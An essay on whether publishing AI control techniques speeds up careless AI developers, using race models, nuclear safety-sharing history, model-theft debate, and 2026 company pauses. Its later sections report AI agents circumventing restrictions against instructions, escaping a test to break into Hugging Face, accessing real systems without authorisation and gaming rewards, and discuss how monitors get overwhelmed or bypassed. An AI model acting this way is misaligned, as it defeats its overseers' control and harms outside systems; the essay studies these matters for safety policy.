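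A less cautious AI developer resembles a state with high enmity in some respects. It may deploy its strongest models freely because it can't bear to lose or because it thinks a disaster is unlikely. In either case, a safeguard can't make it much more reckless. Moderately careful rivals have more room to become less careful. On this reasoning, publishing a small improvement in safeguards could do the most harm among developers that were holding back, while a careless developer could benefit most.

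Stafford and colleagues suggest that it would sometimes be better for scientists to delay sharing safety research on powerful weapons until the research can reduce the risk substantially. Scientists could also make a less powerful version safer, so that states have a reason to choose it over a more dangerous one. A rough equivalent in AI would be to improve what a developer can do with older models it already trusts.

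### Helping a laggard catch up

Published techniques can also change who is ahead, and the effect again depends on enmity. Stafford and colleagues find that the most dangerous laggard is one that badly wants to win and has a decent chance of winning with the technology it already has. It cuts corners because it has little hope of winning without doing so. The leader may then take more risk too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If such a laggard catches up, it can compete with a version of the technology that it understands better, and the overall risk falls.

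When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win even by cutting corners, the laggard stays out of the contest. If it catches up, it joins, and the overall risk rises. So a published control technique that helps a laggard close the gap could lead a desperate competitor to cut fewer corners, or it could bring in one that had stayed out. Stafford and colleagues warn against using this result as a general reason to widen or narrow gaps between rivals, and they think reducing enmity may work better. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the leader shares discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology.

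The players in the model are states seeking a decisive military or political advantage, so applying these results to AI companies is an inference that needs care. A company that comes second can often go on selling its products, and courts or regulators can punish it for an accident. Some of the model's conclusions also hold under different assumptions. Stafford and colleagues obtained similar results with more than two players, and with a disaster that mainly harms the state responsible for it. However, their November 2022 draft is labeled "preliminary", and a study from July 2026 still cited that draft.

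The model also gives states a fixed chance of learning more in each period, which omits a central feature of AI control: a developer that uses untrusted AI models for research would learn faster. In the model, faster learning could shorten the dangerous period before a state masters the technology. But the next AI system may be more dangerous than the present one, and no level of knowledge guarantees safety. Stafford and colleagues found largely similar results in a version without a perfectly safe level, but they kept the pace of learning fixed there too.

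### Developers with no room to take more risk

A related model covers companies as well as states. Robert Trager and four colleagues described it in an August 2022 working paper. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published that December, introduces the model with a puzzling scenario. Researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and they tell every relevant company and government about it. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

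The breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, which raises the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A company can then build a more powerful system and return to its old level of risk. For example, if a system with a performance score of 50 used to carry a 10% risk and now carries 5%, the company might push the score to 70 and accept 10% again. According to Modeling Cooperation, competition can lead companies to give up the whole safety benefit for performance.

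This trade has a limit, which the group calls the performance boundary, beyond which extra performance costs too much to be practical. A company that cares little about safety may already operate at this boundary, in which case it can't trade added safety for performance and simply becomes safer. A more careful company operates well below the boundary and has room to make the trade. Small safety improvements may then achieve nothing, and total safety rises only once they are large enough to bring companies to the boundary. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when AI companies are not safety-conscious.

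This agrees with the high-enmity result in the model of two states, and with the earlier case of the undeterred developer, which uses its strongest model for everything with or without safeguards. The two models differ on how likely a safeguard is to make matters worse overall. Modeling Cooperation calls this highly unlikely in practice, because it requires an improvement that works equally well at all levels of performance and a particular mathematical rule for who wins. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, it happens under much less unusual conditions. This is probably partly because their states have only a few versions to choose from, so a small gain in safety can lead a state to choose a much bolder deployment. Developers can usually adjust more gradually, for example by giving a model slightly more access, so a safeguard should more often lose part of its benefit than make matters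 worse overall.

The boundary is less reassuring for control than for most safety work, because a technique that lets a developer use untrusted models for research may help the developer discover more powerful methods, which would push the boundary outward. The web app's model does not include this effect. Modeling Cooperation expects that if the boundary moved outward, even careless companies would show some risk compensation, though probably less than companies far from the boundary.

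### More resources, and more companies in the race

Economists have since modelled companies directly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

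They also find a critical number of firms, below which firms can expect to benefit from achieving AGI and above which they race even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on how dangerous it is reverses at this critical number. Control techniques are a little like extra resources, since they let a firm get more work out of the models and computers it has. If the comparison holds, publication would always bring AGI closer, but its effect on the danger would depend on how many firms are racing. The comparison is loose, though, because a safeguard also changes how much a firm must give up to be safe.

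*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably promote safety when their competitors are nearly as cautious. A subsidised developer puts pressure on its rivals, which may respond by taking less care. If those rivals were fairly careful to begin with, the safety lost may outweigh the safety the subsidised developer gains. Keeping a control technique within a few careful companies could have a similar effect.

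### When a paper reveals how strong a model is

When a company publishes a paper about its safeguards, it may describe how much research its agents do and what it has to protect against. Rivals can use these details to estimate how capable the agents are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when competitors learn about each other's strength.

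In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states start with different research capabilities, and each decides how much performance to give up for safety. The state with the higher remaining performance is more likely to win, and its advantage grows with a parameter called decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 50. The winner then deploys the technology, and the less it has invested in safety, the more likely a disaster is.

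Learning each other's capabilities can make the states compete more or less. If they learn that they are far apart, they compete less because neither gains much by cutting safety, but if they are close, each has a strong reason to cut safety and edge ahead. Averaged over the possible capabilities, the race is less risky when both states' capabilities are public than when each knows only its own, except when decisiveness is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein, who later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one. His remark fits the case in which information reduces competition.

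It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with technologies that improve on an existing one, because developers can see how their efforts translate into success. New language models often fit that description, which would make disclosure more dangerous, though research still involves much luck. A paper on safeguards also reveals much less than the model's public case assumes, where each state knows exactly how capable both are. A company that reads about one rival's agents still has to guess how capable its other rivals are. Disclosure would matter most when it corrected a serious mistake, such as a belief that a distant rival was about to catch up.

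In another version of the model, either the winner or the loser of the race can cause a disaster. The more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, regardless of what the states know about each other. This version fits AI control better, because any company that uses powerful AI internally can cause serious harm, even if it never takes the lead. The winner therefore has a reason to want its rivals to have good safeguards.

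### An experiment with human players

Formal models assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company that develops a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did.

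Each race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after every round. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

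Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people. After dropouts and exclusions, their main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The data supported none of their preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice among gambles, didn't predict their choices either.

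The group with a 10% maximum risk, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant but modest, and it gives a rough measure of risk compensation. The maximum risk was one-sixth of that in the 60% group, while the share of Unsafe choices was only about 15% higher. At those average shares, a winner's chance of a setback would be about 6% in the 10% group and 33% in the 60% group, so the extra risk-taking would offset little of the safety benefit.

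That result may make safeguards in general look more effective than they are. Participants who already chose Unsafe more than half the time could not have doubled their risk-taking, whereas a developer may be able to give its models many times more tasks. The low-risk group also took part later and included a much larger share of South Africans, so the groups differed in more than the level of risk. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player responsible for it, while a failure of control could harm many people outside the company.

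The effect in the paper's title, that people take more risks when they fall behind, has weaker support. Fernández Domingos and Han found it in exploratory analyses after their original hypotheses had failed. In their fullest model, each extra step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into roughly 57%. But this estimate is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Excluding each player's first move makes it non-significant. The effect disappears in simpler models that don't separate the different histories of play. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the effect, and it can't show how a lagging company would respond to a published safeguard.

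The other player's last move was a better predictor. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose it too were about 1.8 times as high in the fullest model, and more than twice as high in the simpler ones. This too was an exploratory finding, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading it as proof that one move causes the next. If companies respond to each other in this way, a developer that visibly relaxes its limits after adopting a published safeguard could lead rivals to relax theirs, including those that never adopted the safeguard.

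## What another developer can take from a published method

If a developer gives its models more freedom because it has installed a published safeguard, it is relying on that safeguard to work as well on its own systems as it did on the publisher's. The safeguard often won't, because a paper contains only some of what made the method work.

### What a paper carries and what it leaves out

The idea is the easiest part to take. One sentence is enough to suggest that an older, trusted model should review what a newer one does, and an engineer who reads it can start work the same day. A paper also gives readers evidence that the method worked at least once, roughly how well, and perhaps which variants failed. This can save them months of trial and error. If the publisher also releases its code, they can skip some of the engineering.

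The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation divides technological knowledge into technical data, which people can record (blueprints, formulae, manuals), and technical assistance, which includes training, skills and working knowledge. A paper and its code are technical data. They don't include the builders' tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do but can't fully put into words. Someone who has reviewed several thousand alerts may see at a glance which ones need a closer look, but would struggle to write instructions for spotting them.

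The new developer also has to tune the method to its own models. A monitor typically flags an action when its suspicion score passes some threshold, and the right threshold depends on how the agents normally behave. Suppose the publisher's agents take 10 million actions a month and its monitor flags one in 10,000. Two reviewers can handle the resulting 1,000 flags at 15 minutes each. A second developer copies the monitor and its threshold. Its agents also take 10 million actions a month, but they behave differently, and the monitor flags one in 500. The developer now has 20,000 flags a month and needs more than 30 reviewers. If it has only two, it can either leave over nine-tenths of the flags unread or raise the threshold until the backlog disappears, without knowing what the monitor no longer catches.

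OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents gives an idea of the resources involved. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, the company ran its monitor for five months on tens of millions of records of agents at work. About 1,000 conversations, or about seven a day, set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate internal tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. To find these alerts, OpenAI had to pay for a model to read all the records, and it had a safety oversight team and a security incident team to review them. By OpenAI's own account, less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic escaped monitoring, mostly because it came from bespoke or local set-ups. A company whose engineers each run agents in their own way would start with much more unmonitored traffic and would have to add monitoring to each set-up separately.

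Someone also has to act on an alarm. A monitor that detects an agent tampering with a training run prevents nothing if the manager in charge would rather finish the run. A paper can recommend giving the security team the power to halt work, but only the company's leaders can grant that power, and they have to stand by it when it delays a release.

Nobody has measured which of these parts hurried developers leave out, but the effort and expense each requires allow a guess. Even a hurried developer will probably install the code, because that is quick and the company can point to it afterwards. The developer may save computing power by monitoring only a sample of the work. Tuning is easy to skip because an untuned monitor still runs and produces alerts, so nothing looks broken. Trained reviewers are an ongoing expense, and the best candidates are often people the company wants for research.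 Willingness to stop is probably the part most likely to be missing, because a company gives up nothing by promising it until an alarm sounds, and stopping is hardest when the company is most pressed for time.

A developer short of engineers could have its own coding agents adapt the published code, but an untrusted model would then be building the safeguards meant to control it.

A developer can loosen its limits simply because it believes a safeguard works. A hurried developer that has only installed a paper's code may therefore get most of the extra speed the method allows but only a fraction of the safety.

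### Weighing harmful and protective uses

Shevlane and Dafoe (2019), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for deciding whether publishing research does more to help people cause harm or to help others protect themselves. They focus mainly on the misuse of AI research. They expect the balance to differ between fields. Publishing a software flaw often favours the defenders, but they warn AI researchers against assuming that the same holds for their own work.

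Applying this framework to control is an inference, since a less cautious developer isn't trying to hurt anyone. An appendix to the paper comes closer, as it covers users who are careless rather than malicious. A control technique can be used harmfully, to speed up dangerous research, or protectively, to keep models from causing harm. Attackers and defenders are usually different people, but a developer that adopts a control technique gets both effects at once. The framework can then help show which effect publication strengthens more.

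**Independent discovery.** Publishing a technique changes little for developers who would have discovered it anyway. Basic control techniques look easy to discover, since companies already restrict and monitor their own staff, and Redwood Research thinks that controlling the first transformative models takes no fundamental breakthrough. What a developer discovers also depends on what it looks for. A company in a hurry has a strong reason to develop safeguards that let it use a model it fears, and much less reason to develop safeguards that mainly protect outsiders. If so, publication speeds up such a company less than it seems to, and improves its safety more than it seems to.

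Using a difficult paper often takes nearly as much skill as doing the research, so publication mainly helps developers that can apply a technique but would not have invented it in time. For an elaborate technique, these might include a developer that is behind but has strong engineers, or a careless leading developer that never paid for a control team. A careful leading developer with its own control team has less to gain, and a small company that runs no research agents has nothing to apply the technique to. Weaker developers can use a simpler technique, but more of them would have thought of it themselves.

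**Sufficiency** is whether published knowledge is enough by itself to do the job. Instructions for making a weapon, for example, are of little use to someone who can't get the materials. A control paper is rarely enough for protection, because the reader still has to supply so much, but it may be enough to reassure a nervous research director. On this part of the framework, publication seems to do more to speed up development than to make it safer.

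**Transferability.** Control techniques developed for safety can easily be used to speed up research too, though they vary a good deal in how much they help. A method for getting honest work out of a scheming model helps a lot, while a plan for shutting agents down after an incident and preserving the evidence helps little, so the worry about publication applies much more to the method.

Publication helps defenders only if they can build a defence that works. They may be able to build one against early models that try to sabotage code, but they have no comparable defence against a race. If a published technique lets a careless company finish its next model six months sooner, its rivals can't use the same paper to undo the effect, and they would also speed up if they adopted the technique.

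Each developer has to install, tune and staff its own version of a control technique, whereas a software company can write a patch once and send it to all its users within days. A developer might loosen the limits on its models the day it installs a monitor, then take six months to get the monitor working properly. In the meantime, its models would have more freedom and the monitor would provide little of the promised protection.

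The framework has no way to combine these factors into a single score. Other developers will probably discover simple techniques on their own, so publishing them makes little difference, for better or worse. The effect of publishing elaborate techniques depends largely on whether developers in the Goldilocks zone have the staff and patience to apply the whole method. Publication is most likely to make developers more dangerous if they copy only enough to reassure themselves.

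### Sharing nuclear safety technology

States have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. An accidental or unauthorised explosion anywhere could start a war, so an experienced nuclear power has a strong reason to help other states, even hostile ones, keep their weapons safe. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) asks why states nevertheless withhold such help. The United States shared safety and security technologies with Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Russia, but withheld key techniques from China and Pakistan.

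A permissive action link (PAL) is an electro-mechanical lock that limits unauthorised launches of nuclear weapons by requiring a code. An environmental sensing device can distinguish a weapon's normal flight from something abnormal, such as a fall from a truck. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, wanted every nuclear state to have PALs. He said "anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this" and named India, Pakistan, China and Iran.

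Existing explanations for why a state withholds technology focus on its motives, such as fear of political damage at home or of the spread of nuclear weapons. Ding argues that features of the technology matter too. He compares four cases using archives and interviews with elite figures.

| Recipient | Period | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
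| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

One country can share a basic device with another by describing it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that early permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, were simple enough for the United States to explain without compromising sensitive information about its weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union also both saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation.

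A complex device requires much more contact. The recipient needs the tacit knowledge of the scientists who developed it, which scientists pass on largely by talking and working together. But the more they talk, the greater the danger that one of them gives away a secret about the weapons themselves. Ding finds that robust technical cooperation is crucial for transferring complex devices because it builds the trust scientists need to share tacit knowledge without divulging sensitive information. In his account, whether a transfer is feasible depends on this need for cooperation as well as on the motives of the state giving help.

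Four cases can't rule out other explanations. Only one of them involves basic technology, and the only successful transfer of complex technology went to Russia. Russia already had an enormous arsenal, so the United States had less reason to worry that its help would create a new nuclear power. But hostility alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the Soviet Union received help during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War.

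If control techniques follow the same pattern, papers will spread the simple ones fairly well. A developer can learn from a paper to keep its agents in an isolated environment, record everything they do, and have a second model read the records. It is less likely to learn how to test whether these measures together would hold against a capable and hostile model, because that testing takes experienced people.

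That kind of know-how often spreads when people move. Bucknall and colleagues describe how American firms' ventures in China significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry. Their main example in AI is Microsoft Research Asia, founded in 1998, whose first head, Kaifu Lee, went on to found the Chinese AI company 01.AI. A country or company can also be better at inventing technologies than at using them widely. In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding says his book argues that China faces such a "diffusion deficit".

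### When help with safety also helps capability

The American hesitation had causes besides secrecy. Ding reports a concern that sharing safety technology would signal approval of nuclear weapons and so encourage more states to build them. A related concern was that a state with better protection against accidents and unauthorised use would adopt a riskier nuclear posture, a form of risk compensation. Both concerns have equivalents in AI. When a respected company publishes its methods for running models it doesn't trust, other companies may take this as a sign that running such models is acceptable, whether or not they adopt the methods.

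Bucknall and colleagues examine the fear that working with a rival on AI safety research could help that rival. Some safety techniques also improve a model's performance. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Rivals that work together on safety might therefore push forward the world's most advanced capabilities, or one might gain more than the other. A leading state has particular reason to fear that its partner could gain more, either from the results of the research or from the knowledge and resources the state gives it access to.

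Cooperation can also expose sensitive information and give a partner a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in software the two sides build together. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be the most suitable research areas for cooperation between rivals. They compared the risks of cooperation in different areas but didn't measure the benefits, so their ranking can't show where sharing does the most good.

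Publishing a paper avoids some of these dangers because it gives nobody access to the publisher's staff or computers and creates no jointly built software for a partner to tamper with. But without that contact, it also conveys less tacit knowledge than working together would. A company that wants its competitors to apply a safeguard well may have to work with them more closely than it would like, and most of what they learn could be about its models.

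The most serious problem with the nuclear comparison is that a PAL doesn't make a bomb more useful from day to day, whereas control techniques can let a developer use a model around the clock for work that may include building its own successor. So even if the spread of PALs did no harm, we could infer little from that about how much published control techniques might speed up AI research.

The United States could also choose whom to help, while a company that publishes a paper can't choose who reads it. AI models change much faster than warheads. A state can use a sound warhead lock for years, but a developer has to check and refit its safeguards with each new model, so a single transfer of know-how soon goes out of date.

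Other differences make AI techniques easier to pass on. Engineers move between companies, and few work under the secrecy laws that bind weapons scientists. Developers can also share working code, which is far easier to adapt to another company's computers than a lock design is to another country's warhead. The obstacle Ding describes is therefore probably lower for control techniques, though a company with nobody experienced in running them will still face it.

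### Stolen models and published safeguards

Other developers can adopt a safeguard without having the model it was built for. A copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, doesn't include the monitors and reviewers that its developer placed around it. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without those safeguards.

Braun, in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, uses this to question how much good control can do in the next few years. Models able to subvert their developers would probably be very capable in general, so the institutions best at hacking would put great effort into stealing them, or into stealing the insights needed to reproduce them. Braun thinks that AI developers are not on track to withstand such operations. Once a thief has the model, the developer's control measures do nothing to stop the thief's copy from causing harm. Control will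 therefore be useful in the coming years, Braun argues, only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Scheming models are not capable or dangerous enough to be a high-priority target.
- The only developers that build scheming models are ones that can defeat high-priority hacking operations, which excludes today's companies for at least several years.
- Control research done now is useful later, once developers have that level of security.
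- The theft causes less harm than the theft and an escape from the original developer would cause together. Braun considers this much weaker for models that could threaten human survival.
- The thieves apply strong enough control themselves and don't misuse the model.

Other people objected that control was not special in this respect, and Braun agreed that the argument applies to any safety method that takes substantial work after training. One objector added that a stolen model could be dangerous even if its developer had aligned it, because the theft might lead to a war fought with AI or force companies to build more powerful models in a hurry. On that view, poor security undermines alignment research as well as control.

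According to the most detailed reply, control is still worthwhile after a model is stolen. The original developer would still want honest work from its own copies and need to keep them from gaining power inside the company. In the reply's scenario, China steals a model and uses it heavily. The two sides then agree to slow down and take enough precautions to keep the model from escaping from either of them. Preventing escape is the only part of control that China would need to be good at. The original developer could use the time to have its AIs look for a cheaper and more robust way of aligning their successors. But the scenario depends on the two rivals reaching an agreement soon after the theft and keeping to it.

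Publication is most directly relevant to Braun's last condition, that the thieves use control too. One commenter expected hackers to steal the safety methods along with the model, since they wouldn't want to lose control of it either. The commenter therefore argued that developers should publish their techniques and code and advertise why they use them. Even so, the commenter feared that some thieves would cause a catastrophe through foolishness or selfishness.

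A published method could be unusually useful to whoever holds stolen weights. Other developers have to tune the method to a different model, but a thief may have the same model the publisher tested it on. The published settings and results would then apply much more closely, though the thief's tasks and computer systems would still differ. The thief would also need reviewers, and leaders willing to shut down the model despite the effort of stealing it.

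How the paper changes the overall danger depends on what the thief would have done without it. If a state would have run the model unguarded, it may now avoid losing control of it, which protects everyone. But a state that would have kept the model away from important work may instead use it for research or weapons design. In either case, control makes the model more dependable for whoever runs it, including someone who wants it for cyberattacks, and doesn't protect the public from the thief's own intentions.

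The replies persuaded Braun that he had probably underestimated how much control anyone needs to get useful work out of a scheming model. Ideally, he wrote, this would make thieves more likely to apply control or less likely to steal the model, though he put little weight on either hope. Publishing control methods helps with the first but works against the second, because making control easier for a thief to apply also makes the model more worth stealing.

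Someone in the discussion also suggested designing AI systems that work badly without their safety components, so that a thief would have a reason to keep those components. A critic doubted this was technically feasible, and the proposer called the first version an off-the-cuff example. If someone did make it work, the safeguards would stay with a stolen model and publication would matter less.

Keeping a method unpublished may do little to protect it from theft. Hackers who can copy a company's most closely guarded model weights could probably also take its notes on safeguards from the same network. Secrecy would mainly keep the method from developers that don't steal, including careful ones that would have used it well.

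## How far safeguards set the pace of AI research in 2026

The argument that publication speeds up less cautious developers assumes that they hold back models they distrust, because otherwise safeguards would not let them release anything sooner. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work on models or training after models misbehaved, then resumed after adding safeguards. Distrust can therefore stop work at a leading company, at least for a few weeks. It is harder to establish whether the safeguards made the restarts possible.

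### OpenAI's three pauses

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited use by staff, the model got around restrictions on outside access and publicly posted a result that OpenAI had told it to share only inside the company. The task was AI research, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

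OpenAI suspended access to the model. It built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to keep to its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

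This pause fits the premise closely, since OpenAI stopped using a model whose behaviour it couldn't rely on and resumed once it had a monitor it trusted. A replay of a few episodes is weak evidence that the monitor was reliable, though OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

The second pause was much larger. On 20 July, the day it published that account, OpenAI shut down a service that its models relied on during training. Agents in a test had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training, and hadn't monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

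OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a restricted way of running code, then decided case by case which work could resume. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

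OpenAI found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, and on 7 August it restricted work on the model further. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, more than five weeks after the first shutdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the company had restarted the run after introducing new safety and security requirements, and was still holding back some smaller experiments.

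The third pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites, and noted that it was the second halt to development in three months. The pause also covered internal use of the most capable models, so it directly affected research as well as training.

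### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic stopped some of its work before any of these incidents became public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks on which models train) for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those environments only after fixing them.

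The later pauses followed security incidents. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during evaluations. On 4 August the British AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in the institute's testing. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier (a program that labels behaviour as acceptable or suspicious) to monitor them.

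By 31 August the evaluations and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review, and others for an updated classifier. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses in training were meant to give it time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

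Two other developers had similar incidents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions Meta's disclosure that advanced models had accessed real organisations during evaluations. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* lists Google among the companies behind a series of reports of AI misbehaviour.

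### Developments since October

OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said it had used teams of its own agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems and had strengthened its defences based on what they found. Its frontier models now train without live internet access. Engadget reported that OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it, but hasn't said which safeguards would be enough.

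The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have left hundreds of agents' actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

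OpenAI has since made safeguards a more formal requirement. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, or from there to outside users. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that such requirements slow its releases, citing GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

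Anthropic went further at the end of that month, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller internal research projects continued, which Amodei expected to make up for some of the lost time.

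Control could only partly replace such a delay. A better monitor might make Anthropic more willing to train a model whose alignment is uncertain, but it wouldn't stop outsiders from stealing the weights.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though it allows safety work immediately. This measure is smaller but tests the premise more directly, because the company is deliberately keeping its best model away from the work that would speed up its progress most.

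AI companies may never release some of their models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios article for which more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic were interviewed. Employees described unreleased models as more capable and harder to control. The options under discussion included keeping future frontier models within the laboratories and no longer training more advanced versions. A company that kept its models internal could still use them for research, but how much it earned by doing so would depend heavily on how well it could control them.

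### Whether safeguards or pressure restarted the work

The companies present their safeguards as the reason they could resume work, and the pattern of restarts gives this some support. OpenAI resumed tasks one by one as they met its new requirements. In August a significant number of Astra tasks were still paused because OpenAI hadn't moved them to more secure systems. Anthropic restarted environments covered by its new classifier and held back those that needed a better one. The companies would have had less reason to keep these restrictions if they had restarted only out of impatience.

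The argument that pressure set the pace of research rests on incentives and on how short the pauses were. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner welcomed OpenAI's August pause and described pacing as developers giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time and listed market pressure among the factors that would determine how long such efforts last. Several senior people responsible for safety or ethics had also left OpenAI.

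That pressure has since grown. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's outlook. The company also had about $750 billion in computing commitments to meet by the end of the decade. These figures can't explain the August and October restarts, which came earlier, but they make a long voluntary halt look less likely next time.

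Whether safeguards set the pace of research affects the case for publishing control techniques. A ready-made monitor would have let OpenAI restart its largest run sooner if the company was waiting for adequate monitoring, but would only have made the run safer if OpenAI was going to restart it on 28 August anyway because of commercial pressure. Safeguards could set the pace for some tasks at a company and commercial pressure for others.

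The clearest evidence would come from how a company responded when a safeguard failed a test just before a planned restart. Postponing the restart, rather than lowering the requirements to keep the date, would show that safeguards were setting the pace. OpenAI found and fixed new weaknesses before its October restart, but it hasn't revealed whether they delayed it. Internal records could show whether managers had written down their conditions for restarting beforehand and how many exceptions they granted.

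Researchers could also compare tasks of similar commercial value. If those with a working monitor resumed much earlier than those without one, the safeguards probably affected the timing. OpenAI's largest run restarted while some smaller experiments remained on hold. OpenAI may have finished the safeguards for its most valuable work first, or it may have been less willing to leave that work idle.

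In January, Anthropic will provide a test of whether safeguards set its pace, because it has promised to extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the test is imperfect, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and Anthropic itself decides when it is ready. The blog's author still believes that the company did delay something, because it disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

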